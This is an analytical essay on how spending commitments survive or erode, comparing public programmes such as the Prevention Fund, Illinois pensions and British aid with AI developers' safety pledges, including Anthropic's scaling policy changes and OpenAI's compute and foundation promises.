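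Halac and Yared (2020), in *Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification*, study a rule-maker who can pay to check the facts. If checking is cheap enough, the best rule is a limit with an escape clause. The party bound by the rule can stay within the limit without explanation, or ask for a check and, if the need is real, receive the amount needed. In the example, an outside accountant who could confirm the cash crisis would be worth hiring if the fee were equivalent to a harm of less than 100.

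The company could also charge for the exit. In an ordinary year, the chief executive wants to spend 4% and must spend 16%, so by his own reckoning he loses at most 144 from the minimum. In a cash crisis he wants to spend nothing, so he loses 256. If the charge is between those figures, he will use the exit only in a crisis, and nobody has to verify that the crisis is real. He will then spend nothing when 6% would be best, which does harm of 36, compared with 100 if he had to spend 16%. But this is an improvement only if the charge goes to someone who can use it, such as an outside safety laboratory, because wasting the money would do more harm than the exit prevents.

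Governments face the opposite temptation, to spend too much, so their rules usually limit deficits. In *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Limited Enforcement*, Halac and Yared (2022) model a government that can break its limit if it accepts the penalty. They find that a limit the government sometimes breaks is best only if the available penalties are weak and extreme needs are rare. Otherwise, a looser limit that the government always keeps is better. For a developer with little to lose, this supports a modest spending floor with a severe penalty over an ambitious one with many exceptions.

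Germany's constitutional debt limit has an escape clause with several of these features. In an emergency beyond the state's control, a majority of all members of parliament can vote to exceed the limit, but they must also adopt a plan to repay the extra debt. In 2023 the Constitutional Court, which is independent of the government, voided a budget that had moved €60 billion of unused emergency borrowing from the pandemic to a climate fund.

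### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for developing and releasing its most capable models, is a recent test of an AI promise with a trigger. According to Semafor, the trigger in older versions was binary, and the company would stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge.

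Anthropic's main reason was competition. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member wrote that the new policy avoided binding the company in advance. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that Anthropic credited the earlier policy with improving its safeguards and leading OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar frameworks, which California and New York later required by law. But the policy had not produced agreement about how dangerous particular models were, and governments had acted slowly.

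Karnofsky, who had promoted if-then commitments in his Carnegie primer, argued for the change. He was not at Anthropic when it made the original promises. He now thinks that committing to specific measures was a mistake, and prefers goals that the company aspires to meet. There is a case for this, because a company that expects punishment for breaking a promise will promise only what it is sure to do, but it can set goals that stretch its staff. A rigid promise can also require something useless, such as a pause that only lets a less careful rival go first.

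thezvi replies that people had relied on the promises, and that breaking them made it harder to trust Anthropic and harder for developers and governments to coordinate. This objection doesn't depend on whether a pause would have been wise. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thinks the old policy was obviously unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that a company that breaks its promises should still be held accountable. Anthropic's own review supports the point about reliance, since it counts rivals' decisions to copy the policy among its successes. By the time Anthropic withdrew the pledge, it already had that benefit.

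Goals leave outsiders with less to check. thezvi says the new policy contains only statements of intent, so people must decide how far they trust Anthropic's leaders. Those leaders have continued to make some sacrifices. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi recounts that Amodei answered critics by pointing to the delayed release of Anthropic's Mythos model and the company's refusal to sell to firms based in China. Such decisions are evidence about the current leaders, but a researcher deciding where to work for the next five years also has to guess what their successors will do.

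### The exit Anthropic already had

Anthropic's old policy had an escape clause that allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. The rationale was that Anthropic would then add little to the risk. thezvi quotes the terms, and the table compares them with a stricter design.

| Feature | Anthropic's old clause | A stricter clause |
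|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Anthropic | A panel that the company can't dismiss |
| Public reasons | Acknowledge the overall level of risk, including its own | Publish the evidence and the panel's finding |
| Return to the rule | No end date | The exemption lapses after six months unless the panel renews it |
| Cost of using it | "Invest significantly" in making the case for regulation | A fixed sum to an outside body |

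The clause covered a rival reaching the danger first, but not a company reaching a threshold first with rivals close behind. It was too narrow for the pressure Anthropic came under, so the company rewrote the whole policy. Under version 3, thezvi writes, Anthropic is willing to reach a threshold first unless other developers explicitly commit to hold back.

Other developers have similar escape clauses. OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to Rodriguez's *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that the largest developers had weakened key safety commitments while their models grew more powerful, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities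 grow* (2026) reports.

A stricter escape clause might have saved part of Anthropic's pledge. An outside panel could have suspended the duty to pause while rivals raced ahead, and the duty would have resumed when the exemption lapsed. People who relied on the pledge would have known what could suspend it and for how long. But escape clauses suit rare, temporary events, and competition between AI developers is common and lasting. The panel might have renewed the exemption every six months for years. A developer should allow for such a common difficulty in the ordinary terms of its pledge, by making a promise it can keep while rivals race ahead.

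A spending minimum is easier to design that way than a pause. A developer that pauses can lose its position in the market, and nobody knows beforehand how long the pause will last. A floor of 15% of R&D spending costs at most that share, which can still hurt, but the developer can estimate the cost before it signs.

### A clause for the example developer

The example developer could limit its escape clause to cash shortages, which an accountant can confirm from its bank balances and debts. Suppose a shortage occurs in year three, and an independent panel lets the developer pay 7.5% of its R&D budget instead of 15%. The developer would then put off $1.7 billion until year four.

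Delay has to carry a charge, because the developer would otherwise always prefer it: at a 10% discount rate, paying the same sum a year late gains it about $150 million. With a 15% surcharge, it would owe $1.9 billion in year four and lose about $77 million by using the exit. But the debt would also raise the gain from default in year four from $14.3 billion to $16.2 billion, and the schedule already puts too much money at the end. The developer could avoid part of this increase by paying the surcharge immediately from any security it had deposited.

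A suspension should expire automatically, so that full payments resume unless someone acts. Inaction had a similar effect on Diakonia's donors, who kept giving partly because they had to phone someone to stop. A company that wanted a longer suspension would have to ask for it publicly.

Permanent changes need different terms. The promise could let the board raise any payment at any time but lower only payments due at least two years ahead, with published reasons. A laboratory that had hired staff would then have two years' notice of a cut, which addresses much of the critics' complaint about reliance. But when most of the money is due in later years, a notice period protects the smaller payments first. At the start of year three, the board could not cut the extra $2.25 billion due that year or the $5.1 billion due the next, but it could still cancel the $10.1 billion due in year five. To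 protect that payment too, the developer would have to commit to a longer notice period or move some of the money to earlier years.

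## How rising public spending commitments have fared

Five public commitments have records clear enough to compare what governments promised with what they paid. In 2010 Congress created the Prevention and Public Health Fund to pay for vaccination, anti-smoking programmes and similar work, with yearly payments set to rise from $500 million to $2 billion. In 1994 Illinois passed a fifty-year plan to rebuild its pension funds, with contributions set to rise steeply for the first fifteen years. In 2015 Britain passed a law requiring the government to spend 0.7% of national income on foreign aid. Since 1982 Congress has reserved a share of federal research budgets for small businesses. The two American agencies that ran the Human Genome Project, which mapped human DNA between 1990 and 2003, reserved 3–5% of its budget for research on ethical, legal and social questions.

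| Commitment | Years | Promised | Paid | Share of promise paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention Fund | 2010–2012 | $2.25bn | $2.25bn | 100% |
| | 2013–2017 | $8.75bn | $4.67bn | 53% |
| | 2018–2023 | $12.0bn | $5.36bn | 45% |
| Illinois pensions | 1996–2003 | $8.5bn | $9.0bn | 106% |
| | 2004 | $1.8bn | $9.2bn, almost all borrowed | 517% |
| | 2005 | $2.0bn | $1.6bn | 83% |
| | 2006–2007 | $4.6bn | $2.3bn | 51% |
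| British aid | 2015–2020 | 0.7% of national income | 0.7% | 100% |
| | 2021 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 71% |
| | 2025 | 0.7% | 0.43% (provisional) | 61% |
| | 2027 | 0.7% | 0.3% (planned) | 43% |
| Small-business research | 2022 | 3.2% of agencies' outside research budgets | $4.4bn | No dollar target |
| Genome ethics research | 1990–2003 | 3–5% of the project's budget | 3–5%, by the agencies' account | About 100% |

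The health fund's figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *Prevention and Public Health Fund* (2024). For Illinois, Hankiewicz's *Report on the 90% Funding Target of Public Act 88-0593* (2006) compares payments with a 1994 projection. The law set a formula, not dollar amounts. The report's figures for 2006 and 2007 are the amounts the state had budgeted or certified by the time of writing.

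No legislature repealed any of the five commitments. The next table shows what happened to four of them. It omits the fifth, the genome project's ethics share, because that lasted to the end of the project.

| Commitment | What happened | Who acted, and how | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention Fund | Cuts to later payments, 2012–2022 | Congress and three presidents, in five ordinary laws | Mostly savings to offset other spending |
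| | Diversion of $454 million, 2013 | The health secretary, using discretion under the law | Insured people get more preventive care |
| | Loss of 5–7% of each payment since 2013 | Automatic cuts under a 2011 budget law | A smaller deficit |
| Illinois pensions | Contributions halved for two years | The legislature and governor, in an ordinary law of 2005 | A gap in the general budget |
| British aid | Cut to 0.5%, 2021 | A Conservative government, backed by a vote in the House of Commons | The pandemic's economic cost |
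| | Further cut towards 0.3% | A Labour government, by announcement in 2025 | Defence spending |
| | More of the total spent on refugees in Britain | Ministers, under international rules | The rules count some first-year costs as aid |
| Small-business research | Six-month lapse, 2025–26 | Congress, by failing to renew the programme in time | Disputes over foreign influence and other reforms |

### How the health fund paid for other bills

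Public health groups had asked for money that did not depend on yearly appropriations, and the Prevention Fund met that request with a permanent appropriation. One Senate committee had proposed $80 billion over ten years, but the final law provided $15 billion. The fund received the scheduled amount for only three years.

The fund's legal form protected it from neglect but made it useful to lawmakers who needed to offset the cost of a new bill. Under Congress's budget rules, a cut to mandatory spending already set in law for a later year counts as a saving, and Congress often looks for such savings when it passes a bill that costs money. The fund's later payments were large, and no programme had received them yet, so cutting them hurt nobody immediately. In 2016 Congress passed a law that increased money for medical research and covered part of the cost by taking $3.5 billion from the fund's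 payments for 2018 to 2024.

A 2018 law shows how this works against back-loaded money in particular. It gave the people running the programmes a total of $400 million more over the next three years, but cut the payments their successors would receive from 2022 to 2026 by $1.55 billion.

Congress repeatedly delayed the full $2 billion a year. Under the original law, it would have started in 2015, but the 2012 cut moved the date to 2022. The Congressional Research Service's *The ACA Prevention and Public Health Fund* (2017) lists the date as 2025, and by January 2024 it was 2030. By 2023 the fund had received $12.3 billion of the $23 billion in the original schedule, though a supporter could say that Congress had only postponed the increase, since the statute always provided for $2 billion a year eventually.

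In 2013 the health secretary also diverted almost half the fund to helping people sign up for health insurance under the same law. The health department argued that insured people are more likely to get screenings and manage chronic illness. Supporters and opponents of the fund objected, and from 2014 Congress decided each year which programmes would receive the money and prohibited other transfers. This made the allocations much more stable, but it brought back some of the yearly bargaining that the fund's advocates had wanted to avoid.

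The law said the fund should expand the nation's spending on prevention, but there is evidence that it replaced other funding instead. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main federal public health agency, received more than four-fifths of the money. From 2011 to 2023 the fund provided between 7.3% and 12.7% of the CDC's core budget. Although the fund was scheduled to rise, the core budget never exceeded its 2010 level after inflation. By 2023 the fund was paying for 61% of the CDC's immunisation programme and all of a grant programme for state health departments. These figures don't show that the fund added nothing, because the core budget might have shrunk without it.

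### How Illinois kept its schedule and fell further behind

Illinois's plan aimed to raise the assets of five state pension funds from about half of what they owed to 90% by 2045. Contributions would rise as a share of payroll until 2010 and then stay constant as a share for 35 years. Under the 1994 projection, the state would pay only 8% of the fifty-year cost in the first fifteen years and 43% in the last ten.

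The Illinois plan also projected almost no progress for a decade, with the pension funds' assets rising only from 52.3% of what they owed in 1996 to 52.9% in 2006. A pension debt grows unless the employer's contributions cover both the benefits workers earn that year and the interest on the existing shortfall. Illinois's early contributions were too small to cover both.

Illinois followed its pension funding plan closely at first, and from 1996 to 2003 it paid about 6% more than projected. But the pension shortfall grew from $19.5 billion to $43.1 billion over that period. Poor investment returns and more generous pensions caused some of the growth. The largest cause, which added $10.9 billion, was that contributions were too low to keep the shortfall steady. Checking only whether Illinois had made its scheduled payments would not have revealed this problem.

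In 2003 Illinois sold $10 billion in bonds. It put $7.3 billion into the pension funds and used most of the rest to cover its own contributions, including all of the regular contribution for 2004. The deposit reduced the pension shortfall, but the state now owed the money to bondholders. According to COGFA, the legislature's forecasting commission, the law authorizing the borrowing also reduced later pension contributions by the cost of repaying the bonds.

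The plan protected strongly against an ordinary missed payment. Each pension board certified the amount due, and a continuing appropriation funded it without a yearly vote. Hankiewicz wrote that this took the contributions out of the budgeting process and ensured that the state would pay them. But the legislature could still change the amount. In 2005 it replaced the formula with fixed payments for two years, $938 million instead of $2.1 billion in the first year and $1.4 billion instead of $2.5 billion in the second. According to *Illinois* (2005), a post on a public pensions blog, the purpose was to close a gap in the state's general fund. The Civic Federation, a Chicago budget watchdog, strongly opposed the deferral but supported other parts of the law that would slow the growth of pension costs.

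Illinois kept to the plan for eight years, but those years accounted for less than 3% of the fifty-year total. Keeping the promise had cost so little that those years were weak evidence of whether the state would make the larger payments. The example developer's first three years would be similarly weak evidence, because most of its extra payments come later.

Illinois did return to the formula, and its payments became much larger than planned. The Civic Federation (2016) expected contributions of $8.8 billion in 2018, about twice the 1994 projection of $4.5 billion, although the two figures may not cover the same payments. Contributions from general operating funds would use 23.6% of the money in those funds. The pension shortfall still rose from $83.1 billion in 2011 to $143.5 billion in 2025. *COGFA's latest pension report* (Miller, 2025) quotes the commission as blaming mainly the low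 contributions that the formula required. Three of the five pension funds have recently received enough to stop their debt from growing, but the two that cover teachers and university staff have not.

### The SEC's case against Illinois

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged Illinois with securities fraud over how it had described this plan to investors. According to the SEC (2013), Illinois sold more than $2.2 billion of bonds between 2005 and early 2009 without explaining that its schedule underfunded the pensions and put most of the cost far in the future. The state had disclosed the 2005 cuts, but not how they would affect later contributions or its ability to pay them.

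The SEC criticised the design of the schedule as well as the missed payments, finding that the schedule increased the pension debt and deferred the funding. It attributed the misleading disclosures to institutional failures, such as having no procedure for getting pension information to the officials who wrote the bond documents. Illinois settled without admitting or denying the findings, and agreed to an order not to break the law again. The SEC announced no fine, partly because of improvements the state had begun in 2009. It had brought its first case of this kind against New Jersey in 2010.

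The case protected bond buyers but did not require Illinois to put more money into the pension funds, and pension members had no part in it. A public body or listed company with a safety spending schedule could avoid similar charges by stating plainly that most of the cost comes in later years and that it may not pay.

### Britain's legal duty to spend 0.7%

Britain's aid law requires the government to meet a 0.7% spending target but provides almost no remedy if it fails. The minister must explain the failure to Parliament, and may cite the state of the economy, the public finances or events abroad. The law makes this explanation the only way to hold the government to account, so a charity cannot ask a court to order the spending.

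The government met the target every year until the pandemic. It then cut aid to 0.5% of national income for 2021. In July of that year, the House of Commons voted by 333 to 298 to return to 0.7% only once the government was no longer borrowing for day-to-day spending and its underlying debt was falling. Parliament did not amend the 2015 law, so the legal target stayed at 0.7% while the working target was 0.5%.

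The target was 0.7% of national income, so the amount due fell automatically when the economy shrank in 2020. The government cut the percentage as well, because its own finances had deteriorated much more than national income. Setting a commitment as a share of national income reduces the amount due when that income falls, but not when the government's other costs rise.

Labour took power in 2024 having committed in its manifesto to return aid to 0.7% of national income "as soon as fiscal circumstances allow" (quoted in Prospect's *Foreign aid in numbers*). The next year it announced a further cut, to 0.3% by 2027. In Parallel Parliament's *Development Aid* (2026), a minister said the money would fund an essential increase in defence spending. The two governments that cut aid came from different parties and gave different reasons, but neither had to repeal the law to do so.

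Britain spent £13.04 billion on aid in 2025, according to *A day of statistics painting a bleak picture for the world's poorest* (2026), published by Bond, a network of aid charities. At 0.7% of national income, it would have spent about £21 billion. Some of the £13 billion was spent in Britain, because international rules let governments count as aid part of the cost of supporting refugees in their first year. Without these costs, Britain's aid was 0.35% of national income instead of 0.43%.

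Refugee costs peaked at £4.2 billion, or 28% of British aid, according to *UK aid spending set to fall by around 42%*, a summary from the official aid watchdog, ICAI. The definition of aid already covered these costs. Because the government treated its aid target as a limit as well as a minimum, overseas programmes had to shrink as refugee costs grew quickly. ICAI's *Management of the official development assistance spending target* (2025) projects that refugee costs will take up a fifth of the aid budget in 2027–28, leaving as little as 0.24% of national income for work abroad. A safety budget that included product monitoring could similarly leave less for other safety work if monitoring costs rose and the total did not.

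Campaigners still want the government to honour the original 0.7% target. In Civil Society's *'Devastating picture' as UK aid expected to fall to historic low*, one asks Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in 2026, to rule out more cuts and set out a plan for returning to the target.

### Two research shares that lasted

The small-business programme has grown for four decades. Congress first required agencies to spend 0.2% of their outside research budgets on it, then raised the share to 1.25% later in the 1980s, 2.5% in 1997 and 3.2% in 2017. Payments also rose when research budgets did. The Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026) explains that the rule applies to every agency that spends at least $100 million a year on outside research, currently eleven. A smaller companion programme, for joint projects with universities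 and other research institutions, receives 0.45% from agencies that spend over $1 billion. The two programmes awarded about $5.1 billion in 2022, but that total doesn't show whether each agency met its minimum.

Unlike the Prevention Fund, the programme has an expiry date, which gave members of Congress who wanted reforms a way to hold out for them. Its authority lapsed on September 30, 2025, because Congress had not agreed on reforms, and agencies stopped making new awards. Lawmakers were debating how to keep foreign governments from benefiting from the research and whether to limit the number of proposals from one company. Hardly anyone wanted to end the programme. IEDC's *Federal Policy Update* (2026) reports that the Senate passed the renewal by voice vote and the House by 345 to 41.

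President Trump signed the renewal on April 13, 2026, extending both programmes to September 2031. The physics organisation AIP reports that the law kept the shares at 3.2% and 0.45%. Agencies can carry unspent 2026 money into 2027, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild, so the lapse probably delayed much of the money instead of cancelling it. A small company with a few months of cash might still have had to lay off staff before the awards resumed. Senator Ed Markey's *Impact of SBIR and STTR Authorization Lapse* had warned of this shortly before the deadline.

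The genome project's leaders first chose to set aside a share of its funding for ethics research themselves. James Watson, who led the genome office at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), announced in 1988 that the office would fund this work. NIH started at about 3% and later moved to 5%, while its partner, the Department of Energy, set aside 3%. In 1993 Congress required NIH's genome centre to spend at least 5% on this research, unless its director certified that too few proposals were good enough. The centre's successor still has this duty, more than twenty years after the project finished.

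The share of the genome project's budget reserved for ethics research stayed roughly constant after the first few years, so the case is weaker evidence about schedules that rise by design. The commitment was also cheap, at something like $90–150 million over thirteen years if the project cost about $3 billion, the usual estimate. Although the rule secured the money, critics complained that the programme produced academic work without a reliable way of getting its findings into policy.

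### Why some commitments survived

| Commitment | Organised recipients | Share of a growing base | Typical yearly size | Calculated automatically | Visible beneficiaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention Fund | Yes | No, fixed sums | $0.9bn | Yes | Few |
| Illinois pensions | Yes | Partly, a rising share of payroll | $1–2bn, later $9bn | Yes | Yes, but harmed only later |
| British aid | Charities in Britain | Yes | £13–15bn | Only the target | Mostly abroad |
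| Small-business research | Yes | Yes | $4–5bn | Yes | Yes |
| Genome ethics research | Hardly | Yes | About $10m | Yes | Few |

Organised recipients alone don't explain how these commitments fared. Illinois's teachers and state employees had strong unions, and the state constitution prevented lawmakers from reducing their pensions. That protection may have weakened resistance to cutting contributions, because retirees still received the same cheque. In 2023, 111 health organisations wrote to a Senate committee to oppose a further cut to the Prevention Fund, which had already lost half its scheduled funding. Their efforts may have helped prevent outright repeal, which Congress considered several times. Genome ethics research kept its share even though it had hardly any organised supporters when it began.

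Visible beneficiaries seem to help a spending commitment more when a missed payment hurts them immediately. The small-business programmes have funded more than 34,000 companies since 1982, according to the University of Washington's *Trump signs SBIR/STTR reauthorization bill into law* (2026). A company that misses an award knows at once and can call its senator. But someone who catches measles because a vaccination programme had less money probably won't connect the illness to a budget law passed years earlier.

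The evidence is fairly clear that small size does not explain why some spending commitments survive. Congress repeatedly cut the Prevention Fund but not the share for small-business research, even though that research received over four times as much in 2022. A tiny programme like genome ethics may still escape attention.

Automatic calculation protects a payment when lawmakers do nothing, but it did little to protect Illinois's contributions or the Prevention Fund from lawmakers who were ready to pass a new law. In the small-business programme, by contrast, Congress never lowered the percentage, but the awards stopped when it failed to act. A commitment with a fixed formula and no expiry date would continue if lawmakers failed to act, though they could still change it by passing a new law.

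A share of a growing budget is better protected than a fixed sum only if cutting the share saves the payer no money. When Britain lowers its aid share, the Treasury can spend the money on defence. But if Congress lowered the small-business share of agencies' research budgets from 3.2% to 2%, the agencies would keep the same budgets and spend more on other projects. Federal spending would not fall, so Congress could not use the change to pay for another bill. The genome ethics share worked the same way. Cutting any of the other three commitments freed money that a government wanted to spend elsewhere.

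The two lasting shares also restricted someone other than the body that set them. Congress limits how agencies divide their research budgets, and the agencies can't repeal the limit. Britain's government, by contrast, had to meet its own target and also decided what to do when it missed. The example developer is closer to Britain, since its management makes the promise, pays the money and could spend it on other research instead. If a regulator required the developer to spend a percentage of its research budget on safety, that would be closer to the small-business rule, though the developer would have much more reason than a government agency to fight it.

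### How far five cases can go

These five commitments are not a random sample. Several are well known because they failed or caused a scandal, and commitments that governments quietly kept attract less study. We therefore cannot estimate how often rising public commitments fail from the three failures here. The explanations that fit best are that cutting the two surviving shares would save no money and that a higher authority imposed them. Both explanations came from these same five cases, and a different set might support another one.

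*After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010), a larger study, followed federal domestic programmes created between 1971 and 2003 and found them more vulnerable when the balance of the parties in Congress had shifted since enactment. None of the table's columns measures changes in political control. The Prevention Fund partly fits the study's finding, because Republicans won the House a few months after Congress created the fund, and the first cut followed in 2012. But a Democratic Senate and President Obama also accepted that cut. British aid fell under both main parties, so a payer's need for money may sometimes matter more than who is in charge.

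## What has been promised for AI safety

Congress protected small-business research by imposing a rule that federal agencies could not repeal. No legislature appears to have imposed a similar rule on an AI developer, so most promises to fund safety come from the organisations that would have to pay, and they can usually change those promises.

### OpenAI's 20% of compute

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised the effort 20% of the compute it had "secured to date", over the next four years. It hoped to solve the main technical problems in that time, starting by building an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person.

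OpenAI's promise was more specific than most safety promises because it gave a number, the base it applied to and an end date. OpenAI also described the purpose narrowly. The new team's work would add to existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. OpenAI expected many teams to contribute, so the compute set aside for the problem was not necessarily reserved for one department.

But OpenAI did not publish how much compute it had secured, or how much of the 20% it would provide each year. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), an investigation for Fortune, cites a person familiar with the team's work who said there were never clear rules for calculating the figure. The team didn't know whether it would get 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1–2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

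These readings differ widely. Suppose the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could supply 100 units of work a year, and OpenAI's total capacity then doubled every year.

| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of all compute each year | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 |
| 20% of the 2023 level each year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% of the 2023 level each year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
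| 1% of the 2023 level for three years, then the rest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |
| *OpenAI's total compute* | *100* | *200* | *400* | *800* | *1,500* |

The words "secured to date" suggest that OpenAI's pledge was based on the compute it had secured by 2023, not on everything it would have later, as many people assumed. If OpenAI meant 20% of the 2023 level each year, the commitment would be large at first but fall to 2.5% of the company's compute by year four. If it meant 5% of the 2023 level each year, the share would fall from 5% to 0.6%. "Secured" is also ambiguous, because it could include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not received.

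OpenAI's real growth was faster than in this example. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, has put its capacity at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 and about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. If OpenAI had set aside a fifth of its 2023 capacity for the problem every year, that would have been only about 2% of its capacity by 2025. The share of actual computing would have been even lower, because newer chips do more work per watt.

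### What the team received

The Superalignment team lasted ten months. About half a dozen people familiar with its work told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team's compute came from the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Between reviews, researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute, but OpenAI's leaders routinely turned the team down.

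These people spoke anonymously, some because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Jan Leike, who had led the team with chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, made a similar complaint publicly when he resigned in May 2024, writing that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". In 2026 The New Yorker put the team's share of compute at 1–2%.

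That is too little for a promise of 20% or even 5% a year. It doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its word, because the four years run until July 2027 and the company could claim it always planned to provide most of the compute at the end. A promise with no yearly amounts lets whoever made it claim this until the deadline.

Five of the people Kahn interviewed said the team's compute shortages got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other directors fired chief executive Sam Altman, who returned within days. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue successfully for its compute. But another source said the shortages went back to the beginning. Either way, the team had to win an internal argument for compute every quarter, although OpenAI had publicly announced a four-year commitment.

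OpenAI disbanded the team after Sutskever and Leike left, and moved its remaining members, about 25 people in all, to other jobs. At least six other safety researchers had also left in the preceding months. The company may therefore have lost some staff by defaulting on its commitment, but those who left had other grievances too. Daniel Kokotajlo, for instance, said he had lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle very capable AI responsibly.

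### OpenAI's later account of the pledge

In the summer of 2024, five US senators asked OpenAI whether it still planned to honour its 20% compute commitment. *Letter to OpenAI*, published by Senator Schatz's office, asks the company to describe its steps if so, and otherwise to give the percentage of compute going to safety research, so OpenAI could avoid the request for a percentage by answering yes. OpenAI replied that it continued to uphold the commitment, and that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company rather than one team.

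| Statement | Base | Purpose | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, July 2023 | Compute secured to date | Superintelligence alignment | Four years |
| Letter to senators, July 31, 2024 | Compute OpenAI "had secured" | AI safety | "Multi-year" |
| Altman's post, August 1, 2024 | "The computing resources" | Safety efforts across the company | None given |

BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024) summarised the letter as a promise of 20% of OpenAI's computing resources over multiple years, without mentioning that the base for the 20% was fixed in 2023. Altman's post, which NDTV's article of the same title reproduces, could easily give the same impression. The promise therefore sounded larger in 2024 than it was, at least to anyone who hadn't read the original.

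OpenAI has a point about the team, since the 2023 announcement did say that many teams would contribute. The broader purpose it gives is harder to defend, because "safety" includes work on current products, which the announcement had kept separate. Suppose that work already used 4 of the example's 100 units every year, or 16 units over four years. If OpenAI owed 20 units in total and could count this work, it would have to add only 4.

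OpenAI clearly specified only one of the six parts of a commitment, the payer. It gave a percentage without saying what quantity it applied to, and set an end date but no yearly schedule. The pledge gave no recipient a right to the compute, set no trigger for an increase, and stated no penalty for default. OpenAI also didn't promise to report how much compute it had used, so even if it kept the pledge, it could not easily have proved it.

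### The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion

OpenAI's nonprofit parent has since committed $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience". It did so in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation under an agreement with regulators. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company and received a 26% stake, then worth about $130 billion. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) notes that the foundation gave no time frame for the $25 billion.

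In March 2026 the foundation also promised at least $1 billion in grants in the near term. The deadline is either March 2027 or December 2026, because WTOP News reports theLinked period as the next year and Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports it as the current year. *OpenAI基金会的资金，会有多少投向AI风险防控？* (产经前哨, 2026), an AI-written summary of public information including a tax filing, reports that the foundation approved grants worth $1 billion in eight months and has paid out several hundred million dollars. The foundation therefore seems to have kept the promise if approved grants count, but may not have if only money paid out counts.

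This is a large increase for an organisation with little recent experience of giving. The nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, after it set up its for-profit subsidiary. It gave away $7.6 million in 2024 and about $41 million in 2025. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told WTOP News that tax forms are a poor guide to how far OpenAI serves its mission, which also depends on what its products do. The forms are more useful for checking whether the foundation keeps a promise to give money away.

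The $25 billion has no yearly schedule. If the foundation gave $1 billion a year, it would take 25 years to give the full amount. If it started at $1 billion and doubled its giving every year, it would finish in the fifth year and give 40% of the money in that year. Both patterns are consistent with what it announced.

The OpenAI Foundation also has not said how it will divide the $25 billion between health and AI resilience. It lists resilience as one of its three initial priority programmes. According to Observer, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba leads the programme, which will work on making models safer, protecting young users and preparing for biological threats, including natural ones. If the foundation split the money evenly, resilience would receive $12.5 billion. A third of that for model safety would be about $4.2 billion, and a tenth would be $1.25 billion.

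Past grants don't settle the question. In 2024 the nonprofit gave $1 million to an AI safety fund at the Meridian Institute and $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for superalignment research. Together these made up about a quarter of its very small total giving that year. Its 2025 grants went mainly to community organisations, and it repeated that programme in October 2026. *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) names 163 nonprofits that will share $50 million for local services, arts and journalism. The recipients can use any AI tool, or none. These grants may be worthwhile, but a reader who saw only the headline total could mistake them for spending on AI safety.

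### What the attorneys general can enforce

The attorneys general of California and Delaware can sue over misuse of the foundation's assets, and they can also hold OpenAI to the conditions they negotiated in 2025. Those conditions mainly concern control of the company. For example, a safety committee of the nonprofit oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models, and the company's directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders' interests on safety questions.

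These powers are useful for protecting the foundation's stake, but less useful for speeding up its grants. An attorney general who thought the foundation was giving too slowly would probably have to show that its directors were neglecting their duties. That would be difficult if no deadline had passed and the directors could say they planned to spend the rest later.

American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their investment assets every year. According to 产经前哨, the OpenAI Foundation has no such minimum and had about $167 billion in assets at the end of 2025, mostly shares and warrants in OpenAI. Five percent of that would be about $8.4 billion a year, over eight times what the foundation promised for the first year.

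### Is the foundation giving too slowly?

Critics argue that the foundation should spend faster whatever happens to OpenAI. If the company keeps growing, the foundation's stake may rise in value by much more than it gives away. At 20% growth, a $167 billion stake would gain $33 billion in a year, and $1 billion of grants would be 3% of that. If AI transforms the world soon, grants made afterwards will come too late to affect how it happens. And if investors lose confidence in AI companies, the stake could lose most of its value before the foundation has used it.

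The best reply is that the shares may grow faster than the value of early work declines. Someone who expects the stake to become 100 times as valuable in six years might reasonably prefer to wait, since each $100 kept now would pay for $10,000 of grants then. But waiting is better only if $10,000 of safety research in year six is worth more than $100 of it today, and the research may be useless by then if the dangerous period has ended. The argument for waiting is stronger for health grants, which will probably still help people in year six.

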